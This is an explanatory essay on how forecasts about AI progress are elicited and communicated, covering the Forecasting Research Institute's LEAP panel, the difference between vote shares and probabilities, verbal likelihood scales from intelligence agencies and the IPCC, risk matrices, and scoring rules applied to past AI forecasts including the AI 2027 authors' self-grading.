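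Titotal suggested asking experts separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of the panel's answers. Experts would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress. They would then give either the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, or the share of the panel they would expect to agree with them if progress really were rapid. The institute could score the predictions about the panel, and the first answer would show readers what the experts thought.

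A later LEAP question is clearer, although it still relies on the panel's judgment. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. This event either happens or doesn't, so the answer is a probability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 80% among experts. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

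The same publication gives 2050 as the experts' median year for this agreement, assuming it comes before 2100. Under the same assumption, the chance is 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. If agreement has only an 80% chance of coming before 2100, its overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, between 2050 and 2065. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts' forecasts sound earlier than they were.

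### How slow was "slow"?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow one, AI could also write a song as good as a record label's, resolve most customer complaints, and plan and book a week's family holiday. She thought this described something close to AGI. In a comment on titotal's analysis, she put the chance of AI gaining such abilities by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. For comparison, she cited a Metaculus forecast of reliable general household robots in 2032.

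A co-author replied that some participants held the opposite view, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. The report had described that scenario as progress levelling off near the current state. People who read the same description so differently can't have meant the same thing by "slow", even if they gave it the same probability.

LEAP's later results suggest that the answer depends on the ability in question. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person just over three hours, with an 80% success rate. A system like that might already manage half of the day-long tasks, although test problems are usually tidier than freelance jobs. This result doesn't show whether AI can do physical tasks such as unloading a dishwasher.

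The institute's defenders also pointed out that "slow" was the best match for anything slower, including no progress at all. The three options therefore cover every case, as a partition must, but a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects steady improvement or someone who expects AI to stall. The report's phrase about progress levelling off describes only some of those votes.

Calling such a capable AI "slow" might also have influenced the answers. A panelist who expected small improvements may have concluded that the survey's expert writers considered much faster progress normal, and raised her estimates. A grant-maker who had recommended funding for the institute doubted that this mattered much, since the panelists gave the slow scenario a modest share. Bouchard replied that a very high share could also have been cited as evidence that the wording hadn't swayed them. The only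 good test is to give randomly chosen panelists a different version, perhaps with a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves, and compare the answers.

The report's author defended having only three scenarios, saying that longer surveys tire people and make their answers worse. He agreed that wording always has some effect and said LEAP was testing for it. He advised readers to use other questions for extreme outcomes.

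### Economists and the three scenarios

Karger and colleagues, from the same institute and several universities, used the three scenarios again in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. This time, participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. These answers are closer to credences than LEAP's vote shares, though they still depend on how participants expect the panel to judge.

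| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists' 14% and LEAP's original 23% come from surveys that differed in their questions, participants and dates. The gap between the two figures doesn't by itself show that economists expect slower progress than other experts, or that opinion had shifted.

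In a wave of LEAP from February and March 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, compared with 10% in the economists' survey. A gap remains even when both groups are economists, and it may come from how the two surveys recruited people. Timing could matter too, because the LEAP wave took only three weeks and some participants in the other survey had answered months earlier.

Recruitment is a concern with the economists' survey. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. It took eight hours on average, which probably produced more careful answers but put many people off. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting their answers by experience and location made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for other differences, such as a stronger interest in AI.

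A likelihood ranking of these scenarios also leaves out much of what the economists disagreed about. Karger and colleagues found that disagreements about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from what people thought highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how soon they expected it. Two economists could both give the rapid scenario a 14% chance and still disagree strongly about how it would affect growth and jobs.

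In later LEAP waves, the institute asked for forecasts conditional on the scenarios. In 2026 it asked panelists when a rapid scenario would arrive, and how likely a catastrophe would be if progress by 2030 turned out slow or rapid. It defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. The figures for 2030 were 0.08% and 1%.

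These figures are useful for planning because they can be used without knowing how likely rapid progress is. They don't prove that speeding up AI would itself multiply the risk by five, because a world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as more intense competition between countries. Calculating the overall risk also requires the probability of each scenario. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, that scenario contributes 1.4 percentage points to the risk by 2100, and if it has a 23% chance, it contributes 2.3. An analyst who used LEAP's vote share as a probability would repeat the original mistake in the new estimate.

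### Averages, medians and disagreement

Murphy and colleagues reported medians for most LEAP questions but averages for the scenarios, because each person's scenario probabilities sum to 100% and averages keep that property, while medians generally don't. The choice can change the ranking, as the economists' survey results show.

| Group | Measure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
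| Superforecasters | Average | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 100% |
| Superforecasters | Median | 40.5% | 46.0% | 10.0% | 96.5% |
| General public | Average | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 99.9% |
| General public | Median | 30.0% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 94.0% |

Superforecasters considered slow progress the most likely scenario by the average, but moderate progress by the median. For the public, slow and moderate progress were practically tied by the average, but moderate was well ahead by the median. Both measures correctly describe the same answers. They differ because a minority were very confident of slow progress, which raised its average, while the median did not depend on how confident they were.

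The choice between average and median matters even more for rare events. If nine experts give a catastrophe 0.1% and a tenth gives it 30%, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 3.1%. One person who misplaced a decimal point can dominate the average, but the median stays at 0.1% even if the tenth expert is the only one who knows about a serious danger. The Delphi study used averages for its catastrophe figures and LEAP used medians, so this choice could explain some of the gap between them.

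Neither measure shows how much the experts agree. In the economists' survey, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of slow progress at 16.5% or less, and another quarter put it at 60% or more. An average near 40% could make it look as if they shared a moderate view.

Individual experts can be uncertain too. Across the LEAP questions that allowed panelists to express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the total variation in forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between people. Experts who are all unsure may need better evidence, but if each is confident of a different answer, it would help to find out what they disagree about, which a group average would hide.

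Turning a group's median forecast into a likelihood tier can hide wide disagreement. LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. The median expert gave 60%, which would usually count as likely. But a quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%, which would put the same event in a lower tier.

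## What labels such as "near-certain" and "speculative" convey

The word "likely" conveys the LEAP panel's 60% only to readers who take it to mean something near 60%. Intelligence analysts discovered in the 1950s that people who agreed on the wording of a report could mean different things by it. Governments and scientific bodies have since defined such words in official scales, but many readers still interpret them differently.

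### From "serious possibility" to a chart

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board whose members had all approved that wording. As Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed. When Kent asked the other board members, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

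Kent and a colleague tried attaching numbers to eleven common phrases, but found that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands, centred on 93% ("almost certain"), 75% ("probable"), 50% ("chances about even"), 30% ("probably not") and 7% ("almost certainly not"). They left "possible" off the chart. Analysts were to use it for important matters on which they could give no odds, and never with an adjective such as "serious". Putting "plausible" between "likely" and "speculative" gives that word a place on the scale, which Kent didn't want for "possible".

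Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought he was giving language a false precision. They also pointed out that readers might not notice the care he had taken. He eventually gave up on printing the chart in every estimate. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about others.

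*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where vague wording may have mattered a great deal. In 1961, the US military chiefs privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", while Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. According to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing percentages in two of its main product lines. The official US scale of likelihood still uses words, though each now has a numerical range.

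### Three official scales

The table compares three scales. US intelligence analysts use the first, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203. The second is the probability yardstick in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The third comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010).

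| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK yardstick (approximate) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
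| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The IPCC's bands are nested, so anything "virtually certain" is also "very likely" and "likely". Adjacent US bands share endpoints, so a judgement of exactly 20% fits two labels, while one above 99% fits none. The UK bands have gaps between them, but their limits are all multiples of 5%, so an analyst who estimates in steps of five percentage points can label every estimate except 50%.

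"Almost certain" begins at 95% on both intelligence scales, while the IPCC's "virtually certain" begins at 99%. IPCC authors can also use a few extra terms, including "extremely likely" for 95% or more. The next table applies the scales to the probabilities an imaginary forecaster gave the four entries in the illustrative list.

| Tier in the list | Probability | US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
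| Near-certain | 97% | Almost certain | Almost certain | Very likely, or extremely likely |
| Likely | 60% | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not |
| Plausible | 15% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Speculative | 5% | Almost no chance, or very unlikely | Remote chance | Very unlikely |

The label "plausible" can mislead when it is applied to the automation of most AI research by 2030. At a probability of 15%, a US analyst would have to call that outcome "very unlikely", which few people who saw only the word "plausible" would guess.

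### How readers interpret the words

The psychologist David Budescu has led the main experiments on how people interpret the IPCC's likelihood terms. In an early one, 223 volunteers read sentences from IPCC reports, such as one calling it "very likely" that heatwaves will become more frequent. Budescu, Broomell and Por found that people's interpretations often differed from the official definitions, even when they had the definitions in front of them (*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*).

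*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later, much larger study, with 25 samples of the public, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought the IPCC meant, with lower and upper limits. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. The other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

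In every sample, people took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. Verma, Howgego and Padma report for the news site SciDev.Net that 40% of people who saw the numbers in the sentence understood the IPCC's meaning, compared with 27% of those given a separate table. Budescu adds that people who saw the numbers in the sentence distinguished the four terms better, and that their interpretations varied less between languages.

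But most people still missed the labels' meaning even when the numbers were in front of them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that participants may have let their own views of how probable the events were affect their answers. Someone who doubts that heatwaves will become more frequent might answer 70% even when the sentence gives a probability of more than 90%. Similarly, a reader who finds an AI takeover absurd may lower the author's figure. Clearer wording wouldn't change her answer, because she would have understood the label and disagreed with it.

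Budescu would also change the definitions. He and his colleagues asked people what the words mean in daily life and used the American answers to calculate new cut-off points. When they applied these to the Australian and British samples, about 40% of interpretations fell in the right band, up from 26% under the IPCC's definitions. The improvement is real, but it reflects new definitions applied to the same answers. However, ordinary readers use "very likely" for a wider range of probabilities than the IPCC does, so a definition that matches their usage is less informative about findings with a probability above 90%.

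His other proposals involve less of a trade-off. He wants bands that don't overlap and a numerical range beside the word every time, and he would let authors narrow the range when they know more, as in "likely (65–75%)". The UK Government prefers words because a figure such as 55% could make a judgement look too precise, but a range largely avoids that problem. Numbers don't fix every difficulty, as the "1 in X" surveys showed, but a reader who sees "speculative (1–5%)" at least knows that the author doesn't mean 30%.

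### What rounding loses

Sorting forecasts into a few broad bands loses no useful information if experts can't distinguish 60% from 70%. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They moved every forecast to the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier score, the squared-error penalty described earlier. The table shows the average increase in the penalty.

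| Forecasters | Seven US bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters' error penalties rose by the largest percentages. These percentages are so large partly because the penalties were tiny to begin with and partly because a few questions raise the averages. Their median increase with three bands was 54.7%.

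Much of the loss comes from forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event has a 99% chance, a 99% forecast has an expected penalty of 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99², or 0.0099. Three equal bands change that forecast to 83.3%, the midpoint of the top band, which adds the square of the shift, about 0.025, and more than triples the expected penalty. A correct forecast of 70% also becomes 83.3%, but its expected penalty rises only from 0.21 to about 0.228, or 8%. The official US bands did better than seven equal ones because they are narrow at both ends.

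Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in all seven equal bands, not just the extreme ones. Rounding into seven bands caused a detectable loss of accuracy on 42% of the questions, and a question's region (of eleven) or topic (of fifteen) did little to predict whether precision would help. Skilled forecasters gained more from precision, as did those with more practice, an hour's training or a team to work with. Education and numeracy made hardly any difference. For forecasters as a whole, though, rounding the most extreme forecasts into equal bands slightly improved the median result, perhaps because some were overconfident.

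These forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the study can't show whether anyone can usefully distinguish 60% from 70% for an event in 2040. Seven sensible bands may well be precise enough for most people's AI forecasts. The Brier score also understates the importance of errors in very low probabilities. Rounding a correct 0.1% up to 3% adds less than 0.001 to the penalty but makes the event look thirty times as likely.

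### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use *likelihood* for how probable an outcome is and *confidence* for how well founded a finding is. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a confidence level from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities.

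Authors normally assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only that. They also shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Under these rules, the illustrative entry about AI taking control by 2040 would get no likelihood, and the official AI scenario reports take roughly the same approach to their scenarios.

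Intelligence analysts can give a likelihood even when evidence is weak. British analysts add a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence, which reflects the strength of the evidence and how easily the judgement might change. American analysts can also give both a likelihood and a confidence level, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids them from putting the two in the same sentence.

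Writers still confuse likelihood with confidence. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a 2017 US report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The report contained a chart of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements, so readers couldn't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less probable or only less well supported. *Confident, likely, or both*, a 2020 study of later IPCC reports, notes similar complaints that IPCC authors had applied the likelihood and confidence scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear.

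The two measures aren't fully independent, either. The National Intelligence University gives "almost certainly will invade", held with low confidence, as an example of a nonsensical judgement. That seems right, since a probability near 100% or 0% needs strong support. We can be almost sure that a stranger in a city of a million people isn't its mayor, even if we know nothing about him, because the city has only one mayor. Without a fact like that, thin evidence is a poor reason for a very low probability.

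### The trouble with "speculative"

The label "speculative" often merges a scenario's probability with the strength of the evidence for that probability. Suppose a developer announces a new method of training AI, and outsiders know only that about three in ten such announcements seem to have led to anything. They might reasonably give the method a 30% chance of working, although their evidence is a handful of half-remembered cases. A ticket in a million-ticket lottery has only a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but the evidence for that figure is excellent. Someone sorting by evidence would call only the training method speculative, even though it is far more likely to work than the ticket is to win. If a list doesn't say which measure it sorts by, readers may well think the method is very unlikely to work.

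Kent noticed a milder version of this problem. A 30% chance of an important event is highly significant, but analysts who follow the chart and call it "improbable" will sound more dismissive than they mean to. "Speculative" sounds even more dismissive. When El Louadi calls existential risk from AI a speculative hypothesis instead of a demonstrated probability, he is describing the evidence, and the probability could still be 0.1% or 10%. Likewise, people who fear the worst can't justify a figure of 10% just by pointing out that nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

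A list can avoid confusing likelihood with strength of evidence by labelling each entry for both, such as "about 30%, limited evidence". Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest judging a cause and its effect separately when the effect would be serious. For example, experts might be fairly sure that people would struggle to control AI far more capable than themselves if it were hostile, but very unsure whether such AI will exist by 2040. A single label for the whole scenario would not show that the doubt is mainly about whether the AI will exist by then.

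### Likelihood and priority

A less likely future can deserve more attention than a likelier one. Suppose one future has an 80% chance and would cause 1 unit of loss, while another has a 2% chance and would cause 1,000. Their expected losses, meaning probability times loss, are 0.8 and 20. The second future is forty times less likely but has twenty-five times the expected loss, so someone who wants to reduce average losses would usually look at it first.

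The result depends on the 2% estimate, because the second future has the smaller expected loss if its true probability is below 0.08%. Both 2% and 0.08% are "remote" on the British scale, so readers can't tell from the label which future matters more. Priority also depends on how much each risk can be reduced. If the same budget would halve the first risk but remove only 1% of the second, spending it on the first would reduce expected loss by 0.4 units, compared with 0.2 for the second.

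Many organisations rate risks with a *risk matrix*, a grid with probability bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

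A single probability band can include very unequal risks. Under planning rules published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a natural hazard or accident qualifies for the British government's National Risk Assessment if it has at least a 1 in 20,000 chance (0.005%) of happening within five years. On the probability yardstick, it would share the label "remote chance" with an event a thousand times as likely. The top band of severity can be just as broad. In the Delphi study of AI risks, "catastrophic" covered both a loss of just over $100 billion and the end of civilisation.

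A matrix can also rank the smaller of two risks above the larger. A simple matrix might measure harm from 0 to 1 and divide both probability and harm at one half. It would rate a risk "low" if both are below half, "high" if both are above, and "medium" otherwise.

| Future | Probability | Harm | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 10% | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

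Risk A has more than twice the expected loss of Risk B but gets the lower rating. For both risks, probability and harm add up to 0.75. If that were true of every risk on the grid, each "medium" risk would have a smaller expected loss than each "low" one, and people would do better choosing which risks to address at random than following the ratings. Cox showed that such reversals are a particular danger when the more harmful risks are also less probable. Lists of AI futures often have that pattern, with the worst outcomes in the speculative tier.

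Simple scales have some advantages. A committee can fill in a matrix in an afternoon, people who dislike numbers can take part, and everyone can see which rating they disagree about. The grid above is also reliable at the extremes. Every "high" risk has an expected loss above 0.25 and every "low" risk has one below it, so the reversals involve only the middle rating. Cox recommended caution and careful explanation, and a matrix used in that way can sort out the obvious cases before anyone calculates the rest. But for choosing between two serious risks when one is unlikely and enormous, even a rough multiplication of probability by loss is better than a matrix.

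### Deadlines, definitions and policies

A future can change tier just because its deadline changes. The forecaster gives a 15% chance that AI systems carry out most AI research by 2030, four years away. If the yearly chance of this happening, given that it hasn't happened yet, stays the same, the probability rises to 1 − 0.85^(14/4), or about 43%, by 2040, and to about 62% by 2050. On the US scale, these three probabilities are "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "likely". If a list uses a 2030 deadline for one future and a 2050 deadline for another, their ranking partly reflects that difference.

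Definitions can matter as much. If "most AI research" means most of the new code at one leading company, Anthropic's own figure of 80% for May 2026 suggests it has already happened there. If the phrase also covers choosing the problems and judging the results at most companies, a 15% probability by 2030 may be too high.

Policies are easier to overlook. The "likely" entry is that progress keeps roughly its present pace until 2030. If there is a 10% chance that governments impose a binding slowdown, and the entry has a 15% chance with the slowdown and a 65% chance without it, the overall probability is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 65%, or 60%. A list that assumes no new policy should print 65%, and an official considering a slowdown needs both the 65% and the 15%. In the Delphi study, for example, the experts' average estimates for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell under "unlikely" on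 the US scale with business as usual and "very unlikely" with mitigations.

### A well-formed entry

ODNI asks analysts to address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. An entry about AI needs somewhat more, because people disagree about what counts as the outcome and policy may change the odds. Here is the "plausible" entry again, with invented figures.

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
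| Event | AI systems do most of the research at one or more of five named developers, including choosing problems and judging results |
| Deadline | 31 December 2030 |
| Who decides | Three named outside researchers with access to the companies' records, by majority |
| Probability | 15%, estimated by one forecaster in October 2026 |
| Policies assumed | None; 6% with a binding slowdown and 16% without one |
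| Evidence | Limited, because outsiders see little of the companies' research |
| What would change the estimate | An audit in 2027: 36% if AI already does a quarter of this work, 8% if it doesn't |
| Harm or benefit | Judged separately |

The forecaster's conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each condition, must average to her headline estimate of 15%. If she sees a 10% chance of a slowdown, her estimates of 6% with a slowdown and 16% without one meet this test, since 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 16% = 15%. If she sees a 25% chance that the audit finds so much automation, estimates of 36% if it does and 8% if it doesn't also average to 15%. If the average were 20%, she would be expecting the news to raise her estimate, so she should raise it now. Readers can also judge how settled the 15% is from the size of the possible revisions, which they can't do from "limited evidence" alone.

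The event must also be defined at a useful level of detail. Under the British planning rules, "terrorism" is too broad to be useful, and an attack with a particular explosive at a particular site is too specific. Similarly, "AI transforms science" is too broad, and "OpenAI automates its research in March 2029 after a merger" is too specific.

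## How a ranking of futures can be checked against events

If an entry defines an event and gives a deadline and a probability, anyone can score it after the deadline. A tier label alone, such as "speculative", can't be scored because it doesn't specify a probability. If the event happens, the forecast was very poor if "speculative" meant 1% but much less so if it meant 20%, and the forecaster can choose between those meanings afterwards. Without resolution criteria, she can also dispute whether the event happened.

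Counting hits and misses isn't enough either, because a success rate has to be compared with the probabilities the predictions were given. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which its writers later grade in public. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That success rate of 48% would be about right if each prediction had been given a 50% chance, but far too low if each had been given 90%.

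The order of a ranking can be checked even if the ranking gives no numbers. When several futures share a deadline, a reader can take every pair in which one happened and the other didn't, and count how often the ranking put the one that happened higher. A random order would do this half the time on average. The check can't detect wrong probabilities, because very different probabilities can produce the same order.

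### Two scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the squared-error penalty described earlier, averaged over a set of forecasts, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first two happen. Her score is (0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2²)/3, or 0.07. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The *logarithmic score* depends only on *p*, the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the penalty is −ln(*p*). The same forecaster gave 90%, 60% and 80% to the three outcomes that occurred, so her penalties are 0.11, 0.51 and 0.22, which average 0.28. A forecaster who always says 50% gets an average penalty of 0.69.

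The two rules differ most in the bottom tier. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.9998. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecaster who had said 0% would have an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score still has the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor noted, that exaggerating a rare risk adds little to the penalty. Giving 1% to something practically impossible adds only 0.01.

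### How many claims the extreme tiers need

A perfect record in the near-certain tier is only modest evidence that its claims were as likely as the ranking said. Twenty independent claims all come true 54% of the time if each has a 97% chance (0.97²⁰), and 12% of the time if each has a 90% chance. Twenty successes therefore favour 97% over 90% by about 4.5 to 1. If exactly one claim fails, the evidence barely separates the two figures, because that result has a 34% chance if each claim is 97% likely and a 27% chance if each is 90% likely.

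The speculative tier needs even more claims. If 300 independent claims each have a 1% chance of coming true, there is about a 5% chance that none will (0.99³⁰⁰). So showing that the tier's rate is below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, takes about 300 claims, none of which come true. If one comes true, about 470 are needed. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes only 59 claims if none come true.

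No list of AI futures has 300 independent entries in its bottom tier, and the entries in that tier tend to share causes. A war that halted chip production could make twenty near-certain claims about AI fail together. In the extreme case, twenty claims with a 90% chance each would always succeed or fail together. The chance of a perfect record would then be 90%, compared with 12% if the claims were independent, and the record would provide hardly more evidence than a single claim.

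The middle tiers are easier to test. About twelve of twenty independent claims rated 60% likely should come true, but only about six will if their real chance is 30%. A few dozen claims can be enough to detect an error that large.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the extinction estimates discussed earlier, also asked its 169 participants about nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

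| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the Olympiad, the Brier penalties are 0.84 for the experts' forecast and 0.95 for the superforecasters', and the logarithmic penalties are 2.5 and 3.8. Both groups did badly, but the experts gave the actual result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

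The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI, but the four results in the table are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so forecasters who misjudged that would miss all of them at once. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If the results were as closely linked as possible, that chance would be 2.3%.

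Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median forecasts for that year were 0.32 million tonnes captured among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts were therefore more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may be because people who work on a technology expect more of it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when it advances quickly.

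*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both easily beat educated members of the public. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

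The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A forecaster can build a good record on such questions by rarely expecting anything dramatic. That record is little evidence of whether she would notice a break in a trend, and the lower tiers of a ranking of AI futures mostly describe such breaks.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

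Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a one-year test that compares the median forecasts of 421 participants with the 2025 results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
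| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, although some participants had an advantage. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time the survey opened, and the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks in. The forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Participants predicted more than three times the actual level of public concern. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half, even though they mostly came through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half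 of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

Respondents to the survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI raised the first three, which gives those median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26. That is slightly worse than always saying 50%, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. The fourth forecast could not be scored because OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, a problem that can affect any question based on a company's own categories.

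The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, has again underestimated progress on benchmarks. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three between them. The experts were still wrong, but the progress they expected to take five years amounted to solving only a few more problems.

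In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had reached 3.1 hours before it closed. AI had made most of the progress predicted for the year with more than seven months left.

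### The authors grade *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave the goal of *AI 2027* as "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to judge the scenario by its predictions. The team did so itself in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed trajectory for the future.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
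4. Make the forecast faster or slower to match.

A pace of 1 means the world is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. Over 15 predictions, the mean pace was 0.75 and the median 0.84. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which the team considered less informative than what AI can do. The team therefore combined the predictions by category, which gave a pace between 0.58 and 0.66, and summarised the result as about 65%.

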